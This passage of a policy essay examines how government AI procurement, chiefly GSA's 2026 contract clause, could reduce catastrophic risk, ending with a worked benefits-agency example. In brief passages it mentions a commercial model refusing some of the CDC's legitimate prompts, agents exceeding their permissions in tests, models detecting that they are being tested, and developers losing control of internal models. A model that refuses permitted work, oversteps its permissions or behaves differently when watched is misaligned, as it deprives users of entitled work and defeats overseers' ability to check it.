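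The June draft dropped both terms, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions to suppliers, including written notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination. The final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service and company policies, so an officer should check whether any of the developer's safety conditions conflict with it.

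GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. It took effect on 19 October. GSA can withdraw it without a formal rulemaking, so it may be no more durable than the US flood standard was. A clause already in a signed contract would remain unless the parties changed it.

Under GSA's general memorandum on deviations (2026), the contracting officer decides whether to add the new terms to contracts awarded earlier. GSA can also propose a "mass modification" to every company on its standing schedule of suppliers. In its advice on the March draft, the law firm Bradley (2026) told suppliers to negotiate during the 60 days before acceptance, because they probably lose the chance once they accept. An officer who wants extra safety terms could negotiate them in the same period, while the contract is already open for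 changes.

### Which terms could help with catastrophic risk

The final clause covers chatbots, agents and other products with a large language model as a material feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It expressly includes document and productivity tools. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A system that runs a power grid without a language model would fall outside the clause, although MIRI named control of critical infrastructure as one of its main concerns.

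| Term | What it provides | Possible use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change notice | Supplier reports material changes that weaken guardrails, increase bias or degrade performance, within seven days | Trigger for a review of the agent's permissions |
| Violation notice | Supplier reports material violations of the clause within 72 hours | Warning that a supplier has lost control of its own processes |
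| Testing | Government may run automated tests for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors | Checks on whether an agent stays within its limits |
| Suspension | Government may stop using the model at any time | Legal basis for acting on a trigger |
| Flow-down | The clause also binds subcontractors that handle government data | Obligations for a developer that runs the model itself |
| Exit costs | After termination for cause, supplier's liability for decommissioning stops at 25% of the order | Some help with the cost of leaving |

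The change notice may come too late to serve as a trigger for an agent, because the supplier has seven days to send it. The agent in the earlier example sends 20 letters an hour, and its office can recall at most 200. If it works day and night, it sends 3,360 letters in a week, almost 17 times that limit. In the March draft, the seven days started only when the supplier identified the change, so if the supplier noticed late, the notice could come more than a week after the change.

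The notice also depends on the supplier's judgement. Will quotes the wording "material change that materially increases" bias or weakens guardrails, which lets the supplier decide that either the change or its effect is too small to report. A more serious gap for long-range risk is that greater capability doesn't require a notice. A developer could replace a model with one that works unattended for ten times as long, and the supplier wouldn't have to report it if the guardrails, bias and performance were no worse. The officer would need a separate clause that requires notice of every new model version.

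In its June consultation, GSA asked the public about model changes that could covertly affect outputs or decisions, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. A notice requirement can't do much about these changes, because the supplier may be as unaware of them as the buyer.

The 72-hour notice covers only violations of the clause, not every dangerous event. The developers' test incidents of summer 2026 would probably not have required notice, because they involved no government contract.

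Testing is probably the most useful contract term for addressing catastrophic risk. The government can choose what to test, and under the June draft it did not have to announce the tests or disclose its benchmarks in advance. Secrecy helps because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. MIRI warned in 2024 against relying on known tests because a model that fails one task may still manage similar ones. An agency could give an AI agent a fake payment system and misleading instructions, then check whether it exceeds its permissions.

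The right to test has limits, though. The clause provides for automated assessments, which might not cover a team of people spending weeks trying to break the system. A model may also detect that the fake payment system is a test. Agencies don't have to use the right, so a small office with no technical staff may never run a test.

The suspension terms improved between the drafts. Under the earlier wording, a supplier could have argued that there was no performance issue or that it had already resolved one. The final wording requires no reason, so an official can suspend an agent because of a report about another customer or because a developer has raised its own risk rating. However, it doesn't oblige anyone to suspend an agent, so the officer would still need to add conditions under which the agent pauses automatically.

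Suspending is also easier than ending the order. Suppose an agency ends a $400,000 order because the supplier broke the clause, then spends $300,000 removing the agent and moving its data. The supplier owes at most $100,000 of that, so the agency pays at least $200,000.

The March draft contained terms that would have been more useful here. It required suppliers to use reasonable effort to give the government access to a successor model for at least 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. Agents had to summarise their intermediate steps and show which sources they used, and suppliers had to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. An officer can copy any of these terms into an individual contract, and suppliers have already seen the wording. Early access to new models would prevent more harm than the seven-day notice, because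 the office could repeat its stop drill before using the new model on a real case.

### Obligations that follow the data

Most objections to the drafts concerned which companies the clause would bind. The June version covered developers and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) reports for an industry coalition that integrators, which combine other companies' products into one system, objected that they couldn't answer for what a model's developer did. The coalition also found it unclear when a model had "processed" government data.

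The problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download. A supplier may run such a model on its own servers without signing an agreement with the developer, so there is nobody to accept the flow-down obligations. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, called these obligations unworkable and asked for a phased start (PSC 2026). Nvidia, quoted by Will, proposed the principle that GSA largely adopted: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

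That principle suits a clause about data, since a developer that never sees the data can't leak it. It suits catastrophic risk much less well, because the developer decides what the model can do and how much to test it. The effect depends on how the supplier gets the model:

- The agent sends each request to the developer's servers. The developer handles government data, so the clause binds it.
- A cloud company runs a licensed copy of the model. The clause binds the cloud company, but probably not the developer if it has no access to the data.
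- The supplier runs a model with downloadable weights. The clause binds only the supplier.

In the last case, the buyer benefits because the developer can't change a model that the supplier has already downloaded. The officer can therefore require the supplier to keep the tested version until the agency approves another. But nobody upstream has to warn the buyer about a flaw found later.

The standard for vetting subcontractors changed from "due diligence" in June to "best efforts". Although the new wording sounds stricter, a supplier that can't see a developer's evidence can make its best effort and still learn little. The officer would learn more by asking bidders to list the evidence the developer gave them and state what the developer withheld.

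Other objections were about politics. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and OMB issued a memorandum on them that December. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to how the June draft handled these principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

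When GSA removed most of the language, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological.

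A catastrophic-risk term that only required AI to be "safe" would fail for much the same reason that "unbiased" did in this dispute. Suppliers couldn't tell what would satisfy it, and an official could use it against a company for unrelated reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought even the final wording on accuracy left some room for that kind of misuse. A requirement that specifies a test and a pass mark leaves much less room.

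Tillipman also succeeded by proposing precise wording. At a hearing in July, she suggested three questions for deciding when information about the government's use of AI needs protection: whether it exists because of that use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer how the government works from several records together. The final definition uses nearly the same criteria. Safety researchers who want to influence a clause could learn from this, since a draft test with three answerable parts was easier for GSA to adopt than MIRI's request for confidence that every possible harm is on the list.

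The law firm Alston & Bird sorted the public comments into six topics, including data ownership, human oversight and incident reporting, but none was catastrophic risk. Suppliers had an obvious reason to read the whole draft, while people who worry about loss of control may not have thought a data clause was relevant to them. In March, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the original draft would undermine its own objectives. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors said the June version was better than the first. Organised comments changed this clause, so comments about catastrophic risk might have changed it too.

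### Europe, Britain, California and the Pentagon

The EU offers fuller contract wording than the United States, but buyers don't have to use it. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. There is one version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. Buyers attach the clauses to a main contract that covers matters such as price and liability.

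Under the high-risk version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. These terms are more useful than GSA's for controlling an agent in daily work. They follow the Act in focusing on foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from a particular use, so they don't cover a developer's internal use of its models. The Act addresses large-scale risks separately, through duties on developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of MIRI's threshold. A European officer could at least ask bidders whether the model in their product is in that category.

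UK guidance is less demanding. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives central government buyers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The answers help buyers discover AI use that nobody mentioned, which the study of US cities found was common. But the note contains no safety terms, so the officer has to write them.

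California's March 2024 guidelines for buying generative AI require bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer. The state body's chief information officer assesses the risk before purchase, and riskier purchases also require consultation with the state's technology department. Unlike the UK note and GSA's clause, the guidelines therefore involve a technical reviewer while the requirement can still be changed. However, the risk levels depend on the intended use, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily change them.

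The US Congress has gone further for defence. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, orders the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address tampering, theft and supply chain risks, and the department must add it to its contract rules. This partly meets MIRI's request for protection against the theft of powerful models, and it covers some of the national security purchases that OMB's memoranda leave out. But a securely stored model can still be unsafe to use, and the section doesn't require the evidence about maximum capability that MIRI wanted. Suppliers also have no new obligation until the department puts the standards into its contracts.

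### Lessons from cybersecurity

A supplier can agree to any of these terms without complying. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on cybersecurity because the US government has for years used purchasing rules to raise suppliers' security. The defence department's experience is the most instructive.

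The Defense Department required contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. Contractors mostly attested to their own compliance. Since late 2020, many have also had to report a score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its correct score was −142, but it did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with the company in March 2025.

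One company's case shows that a self-reported score can be almost as wrong as the scale allows and that the buyer may not find out for years, though it can't show how common false scores are. The government could act because US law penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. The risk of a penalty gives even self-attestation some force, provided the supplier has stated something specific enough to be false.

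The department responded with a certification programme, CMMC, under which outside assessors check many of the contractors that handle sensitive information. It announced the programme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. Outside assessments were scheduled to become a general requirement for such contracts a year later, almost nine years after the original deadline for compliance. An AI contract signed at the start of such a process would have ended long before the process finished.

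Audits also cost small suppliers more relative to their size. The department estimated that an outside assessment, which is valid for three years, would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one. These estimates exclude the cost of the 110 requirements, which contractors already had to meet. The sales figures below are invented.

| Supplier | Cost of assessment per year | Yearly defence sales | Share of sales |
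|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $35,000 | $200,000 | 17.5% |
| Larger | $39,000 | $20 million | 0.2% |

An auditing rule meant to reduce catastrophic risk could add to it. A small company might leave the market rather than pay 17.5%. If enough of them did, agencies would depend on fewer suppliers and probably fewer models, so one flaw could affect more offices at once.

GSA's clause is closer to the earlier, self-reported stage. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists how a contractor shows compliance: flow-downs, attestations from subcontractors and records of its due diligence. Even these could strain small companies. GovWin IQ warned that, under the March draft, a small business built on someone else's AI platform might struggle to report every change when the platform updates often. In August, PSC raised a similar concern about costs.

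The government's right to test lets an agency check the product itself without waiting for an auditor, which the early cybersecurity rules did not provide for. If GSA ran one set of tests on a widely used model and shared the results, each agency would have to test only its own permissions and tools. Small suppliers would benefit most, because the largest cost would no longer fall on them. The government could then require outside audits, including private certification, only for agents that can do irreversible harm.

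The wording of the promise also affects how easily anyone can check it. Claims of "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" are hard to disprove, so a supplier risks little by making them. An officer can instead ask for facts, such as the exact model version in use, the date of the last stop drill and how many seconds the agent took to halt. A duty to report every new model version is even easier to verify, because the agency can compare the supplier's notices with developers' published release dates.

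## Whether buyers can reduce catastrophic risk

A supplier can send every notice its contract requires while the risk of an AI catastrophe stays the same. Purchasing reduces that risk only if five things are true:

1. Buyers' money matters to the developers of the leading models.
2. Buyers will ask for safety.
3. Developers respond by changing the model or how they handle it.
4. The change makes a catastrophe less likely.
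5. No better instrument makes purchasing redundant.

Each view can be partly true. For example, a buyer too small to get a developer to change a model might still get it to disclose a test result.

### Buyers' share of the money

It is unclear how much of the leading developers' revenue comes from public bodies. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has litigated against the US government and has filed to sell shares to the public. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the agreement were spread evenly, at $25 million a quarter, it would have supplied at most about 0.15%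 of that revenue. Revenue had also grown by 45% in three months, which reduces a fixed contract's share of revenue by almost a third.

Other agencies buy AI too. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) reports that the federal government awarded over $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to companies whose services rely on AI. That figure predates ChatGPT, and spending has probably risen considerably since. But even if all $2 billion had gone to one developer, it would equal only 3% of Anthropic's recent revenue.

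Companies have more influence as a group because they supply over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Most have little influence individually. The Miami Herald reported that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, but $1 million is about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate.

Small buyers have more influence when they pool their purchases. In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform through which agencies use AI models, so its decision to remove Anthropic's models from USAi in February 2026 affected agencies across the government.

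A government's choice also influences its contractors. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and over 100 corporate customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic told the court that a full ban could cost it several billion dollars of 2026 revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement.

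That estimate probably overstates what purchasing can do, because Anthropic was trying to prove harm and the ban went well beyond what the government itself buys. No procurement officer can cut a company off from a vital chip supplier, but the Pentagon's announcement, taken literally, would have done that to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

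Anthropic's sales also kept growing, passing an annual rate of $30 billion after the Pentagon acted, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. This suggests that a leading developer can afford to lose a very large customer, but a court had suspended much of the ban by then, so a complete ban might still hurt sales. Public buyers seem to have some leverage, mostly through their contractors, but it will shrink if commercial sales keep growing faster than public ones.

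### Who pays and who benefits

A buyer who takes a precaution against catastrophe pays the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Economists call such a benefit an externality.

Suppose a safeguard adds $50,000 a year to a contract and reduces the expected harm to a country of 340 million people by $2 million a year (both figures are invented). The country gets 40 times what the safeguard costs. But if the benefit is spread evenly, an office with 500 staff receives about $3 of it. A company in that position would decline the safeguard, and if it bought it anyway, its costs would be higher than its competitors'.

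A national government has a better reason to pay because it is responsible for the whole population. However, the $50,000 comes out of one agency's budget, and the officer will get no credit for helping to prevent a catastrophe. Many officers also lack the discretion to spend the money this way.

Buyers can also wait for each other to pay for testing. If an independent test of a model costs $5 million, 1,000 buyers could split it for $5,000 each. But once the developer fixes the problems the test found, every customer gets the safer model, so each buyer does best if the others pay. Shared testing by GSA would solve this among federal agencies, though other countries and private companies would still benefit without paying.

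There is little evidence that buyers ask for protection against catastrophe. Even Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues, who want the government to use its purchasing power, concentrate on bias, privacy, human oversight and redress for people harmed by a system. Those are good reasons to use purchasing power, but requirements that address them reduce catastrophic risk only where the same controls also protect against catastrophe.

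### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some large buyers want fewer restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those limits and gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

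In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract term that would permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for refusing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

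The Pentagon held that the armed forces should follow the law and their elected leaders, and that a supplier should have no veto. That principle is reasonable, since voters can't remove a software company. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised practical concerns, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a military operation. He said the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called to ask for them in real time, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

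On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

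The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Instead, it used two laws meant to protect government systems, and Anthropic had to bring challenges in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspended the government's actions while the case continued |
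| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled mostly for Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its powers under a different procurement law. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, or see what staff typed into it. The court also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

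The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the opinion as holding that Hegseth stayed within the limits of the 2018 law and the Constitution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability could itself justify the decision. That reasoning could apply to any developer's model, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

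On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

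The dispute seriously weakens the assumption that a powerful buyer will use its power for safety. The Pentagon's term would not obviously have raised catastrophic risk, since a supplier's limits could also cause a dangerous failure in wartime. But unreliable autonomous weapons could plausibly start or widen a conflict, and the developer thought its product wasn't ready to be used in them.

The Pentagon's leverage was also weaker than its size suggests. It threatened Anthropic with the loss of all federal business but didn't get the two restrictions removed, although OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By April, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A buyer who needs the most capable model can't easily stop buying from the company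 that makes it, and this would also weaken a buyer demanding more safety.

### Special versions and internal models

Developers change products for important customers. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users, with a looser usage policy and more limited monitoring than its commercial product. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to allow the use it needed. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so fewer refusals were probably right in that case.

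These examples support the claim that buyers can influence a model, but they also show how a developer can satisfy one buyer without changing the model it sells to others. If an agency required stronger safeguards, the developer could build them into a government version and sell the ordinary model to everyone else. That would protect the agency from its own AI agent's mistakes but do little to stop a criminal from using the ordinary model to attack a power grid.

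The main obstacle is that some risks arise before anyone buys anything. The distinction matters more than the buyer's size:

- Risks in the buyer's own use depend on the permissions the office grants, how staff supervise the agent and whether they can stop it. An officer can reduce these substantially.
- Risks inside the developer depend on what it trains, how it secures the model and what it lets the model do internally. A buyer normally sees none of this.

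The test incidents of summer 2026 belong to the second group, so a customer's stop command would have made no difference. It also would not help if a thief copied a model before release, or if a developer lost control of an unreleased model it was using to speed up its own AI research.

Buyers could try to influence developers' internal conduct by favouring those that let outside evaluators examine that conduct. This might work if many buyers asked for the same evidence, because a developer can't run its laboratory differently for each customer. But the developer could still decline and sell elsewhere. US and EU rules also limit how far purchasing officers may ask about matters unrelated to the product. In addition, a report submitted with a bid describes risks the developer has already taken.

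Large-scale use can cause harm that no single buyer causes, for instance if thousands of offices depend on one model and it fails everywhere at once. Buyers could reduce this risk without changing the model. A government could cap the share of its essential services that depend on any one developer, though it would have to pay for a second supplier that doesn't resell the same model.

### Regulation, liability and private reviews

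*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) warns that laws, voluntary guidance and procurement rules are not interchangeable, because they create different duties. The table compares four ways of influencing a developer.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The supplier, and the developer if it accepts the terms | Once a buyer has chosen the product | Often the terms, seldom the test results |
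| Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act | Every developer that sells in the market | Before and after release | The rules and some of the evidence |
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Usually after the harm | Court records, unless the parties settle |
| White House review | Developers that volunteer | Around a model's release | Neither the rules nor the results |

Of the alternatives to purchasing, regulation has the strongest case for working better. It binds developers whether or not a customer asks, so no buyer can save money by leaving the cost to others. Fines can also be much larger than the loss of a contract. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in an average year.

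The US government had more effect as a regulator than it had earlier as a buyer, when it failed to remove two restrictions from a contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide to make sure it complied, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The government later lifted the controls.

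The controls were crude, though, because they also stopped harmless uses. Their origin suggests that customers and business partners can also help by reporting flaws. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, Commerce reportedly acted after Amazon told officials how users could bypass a model's safeguards. A company that uses or resells a model may notice flaws that a regulator would miss, and it needs no bargaining power to report them.

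Liability gives developers a reason to prevent even harms that buyers and regulators haven't thought of. Like liability insurance, it can't cover losses larger than the company's worth, and a court can't compensate anyone after a large enough catastrophe. Plaintiffs would also have to prove which model and which decision caused the harm. Liability seems better suited to repeated, medium-sized losses, where developers can learn from early cases what to avoid.

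The least visible instrument is a White House framework for reviewing advanced models. In August 2026, officials presented it to a group of technology companies but declined to publish it, for reasons that remain unclear. Participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Fortune (2026) reports that the underlying executive order says the framework is not a mandatory licence for new models.

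In principle, such reviews can do what purchasing can't, because officials may see a model before customers do and developers may share details that they would never put in a bid. Confidentiality is also sensible for some tests, because published instructions for getting dangerous answers out of a model would help attackers.

Keeping the rules themselves secret is harder to defend. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling," and critics with quite different politics agree. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what it contains (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute fears a "de facto licensing regime." Some in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they don't know enough about the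 process.

A procurement officer can't usefully refer to a secret standard in a contract. A bidder could truthfully state that the government had reviewed its model, but the officer wouldn't know what the reviewers tested or whether the model did well. If the government published even a short result for each model version, with the dangerous details removed, officers could make that result a condition of purchase.

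Officials have considered linking purchasing to testing in this way. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May 2026 that the White House's cyber office was planning to have the Pentagon safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. This would spare small offices the cost of testing, but it would also let one department decide which models every public buyer could use, and that department had just blacklisted a developer over the developer's usage limits. A civilian body with published criteria would be safer.

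### Keep purchasing narrow, or use it now

One can reasonably argue that purchasing rules should cover only cost, performance and present harms. Purchasing officers are good at checking whether a product meets a need at a fair price, but few can judge evidence about loss of control over AI. Each extra condition raises prices and drives away some bidders, often small ones. If society needs protection from dangerous AI, a legislature should decide how much to spend on it and apply the same rules to everyone, rather than leave the cost to whichever office is buying software.

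Supporters of narrow rules can also point to how governments have used broader ones. An administration with the discretion to reward developers for safety can also use it to punish them for their opinions, and the California court found that this happened to Anthropic. The next administration may also reverse the policy. A rule limited to testable features of the product gives officials less room to do either.

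Legislation, however, could come too late to prevent the harm. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the EU has one but has revised the schedule for several of its high-risk obligations. US federal policy still relied on developers' voluntary cooperation in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Meanwhile, offices are signing contracts that may run until 2031. GSA took about seven months to bring a clause from first draft into force, and officials who use such terms will learn which ones work before a legislature makes them compulsory.

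The argument for acting now is strongest for safeguards on the buyer's own use. An office already needs to control what its agent can do, it benefits directly from doing so, and no future law will retroactively limit the permissions it grants today. Most of these safeguards also prevent present harms, so even narrow rules would allow them.

The argument for waiting is stronger for a developer's training and internal use of models, where a buyer has little information and even less control. But asking for evidence takes little effort and doesn't require the officer to decide how a laboratory should operate. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, former advisers to the Trump and Biden administrations, have proposed that Congress mandate outside audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware. A contract signed this month could require the supplier to hand over the latest independent audit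 of the model within 30 days of its publication. Until Congress acts, the office would receive only the audits that developers choose to commission. If an audit law passed in 2028, the office would begin receiving the required audits without renegotiating the contract.

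## One purchase worked through from scenario to contract

Asking for a developer's published audits costs almost nothing, but most safeguards cost money, and an officer has to justify each one for a particular purchase. The purchase below is invented, as are all its figures except those with a named source.

A state agency decides applications for food benefits. It wants to buy an AI agent that reads each application, checks the documents, asks for missing papers, and approves or refuses the claim. The contract runs for one year from January 2027, with four yearly renewals, at $2 million a year. The officer starts with these facts:

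- 1,000 applications arrive each working day, and the agency approves 70% of them.
- The agency must decide within 30 days, or about 21 working days.
- Once the agent is in place, the remaining staff can decide 300 applications a day by hand, at $20 each. Reopening an old decision costs $40.
- The supplier uses another company's model and sells the same agent to 40 states.

The price is realistic. States have begun buying AI to find errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Nevada spent about $1 million, West Virginia spent nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million. Officials in Nevada and West Virginia say their systems assist caseworkers and don't replace them, so the invented agent has considerably more authority than theirs.

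### Six questions and a break-even rule

The officer asks the same questions about every scenario:

1. What is the chain of events?
2. Is this purchase a link in it?
3. What can the buyer change?
4. What evidence should bidders supply before award?
5. Which clause and which trigger follow?
6. What does the measure cost, and is it worth it?

For the last question, suppose a loss L has probability p, and a measure costing C would remove a share r of it. The expected saving is p × r × L, so the measure pays for itself if:

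p > C / (rL)

For example, a $150,000 exit plan that halves a $6 million loss pays for itself if the loss is more than 5% likely. The cost and the probability have to cover the same period, here the full five years, so 5% means about 1% a year.

A rough probability for each scenario is enough. Suppose the agency's staff estimate a 10–30% chance of a shared model failure, 3–10% for tampering or a stolen login, and 15–40% for having to stop using the agent for several months. A measure passes if its threshold is below the bottom of the relevant range. The least reliable number will usually be r, because nobody has tried the measure in this office.

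### A shared model fails everywhere

The developer updates its model, and the supplier passes the update to all 40 states. The new version reads fortnightly pay as weekly pay on one kind of payslip, which doubles the family's apparent income. The agent now wrongly refuses 2% of all applications. Because every state has the same problem, all 40 agencies need the supplier's engineers in the same week.

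States already share products in this way. Nevada and West Virginia bought the same SAS software, though Blake reports no common fault in it.

The purchase affects whether the scenario harms this state's applicants, because the agency can control when it adopts an update and how soon it notices a fault. It can't protect the other 39 states. If the agency takes 60 working days to notice a fault, the agent will have made 60,000 decisions, including 1,200 wrongful refusals. Reopening all of them costs $2.4 million, and legal fees and letters bring the loss to $3 million.

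Sixty days may be optimistic. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

Before the contract is awarded, bidders should name the developer and the exact model version, and run the agent on 500 old applications for which the agency knows the right answers. They should report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals. Supplier evidence can be incomplete, as with Michigan's newer tool for checking SNAP cases. The state reported 17,500 reviews and $150,000 in potential payment errors over three months, but has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly.

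The 500-case test would almost certainly expose a fault that affects 2% of applications, but it would have about a 37% chance of missing one that affects one application in 500. The agency should therefore deliberately include unusual documents in the test and try each new version in a few small counties first. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the non-profit Code for America, recommends small-county trials. If those counties together receive 20 applications each working day, staff can check all 200 from the first two weeks, and should find about four wrongful refusals if the payslip fault is present.

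Renteria also suggests watching for sharp drops in eligibility, which would make a good trigger because the agency can measure them itself. The official SNAP error rate would be a poor substitute. As a finance writer pointed out to Blake, the main rate doesn't count people who were wrongly denied, so a state could improve its rate while refusing eligible families.

The officer has to set the trigger above ordinary weekly variation. With 5,000 decisions a week, the approval rate would fall 1.5 percentage points below the average of the previous 12 weeks by chance about once in 75 weeks, or three or four times during the contract. The payslip fault lowers the rate by two points, so a trigger set at 1.5 would have about a three-in-four chance of catching it in the first full week. Seasonal changes in who applies would cause more false alarms, so the agency should adjust the figure after the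 trial.

When the trigger goes off, the agent should stop refusing people but carry on approving them. A complete stop would leave staff deciding 300 applications a day while 1,000 arrived. After nine days, 6,300 would be waiting, enough to occupy staff for 21 working days, so anyone who applied later would get a decision after the legal deadline. Refusals alone come to about 300 a day, which staff can just manage.

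### Someone tampers with the model

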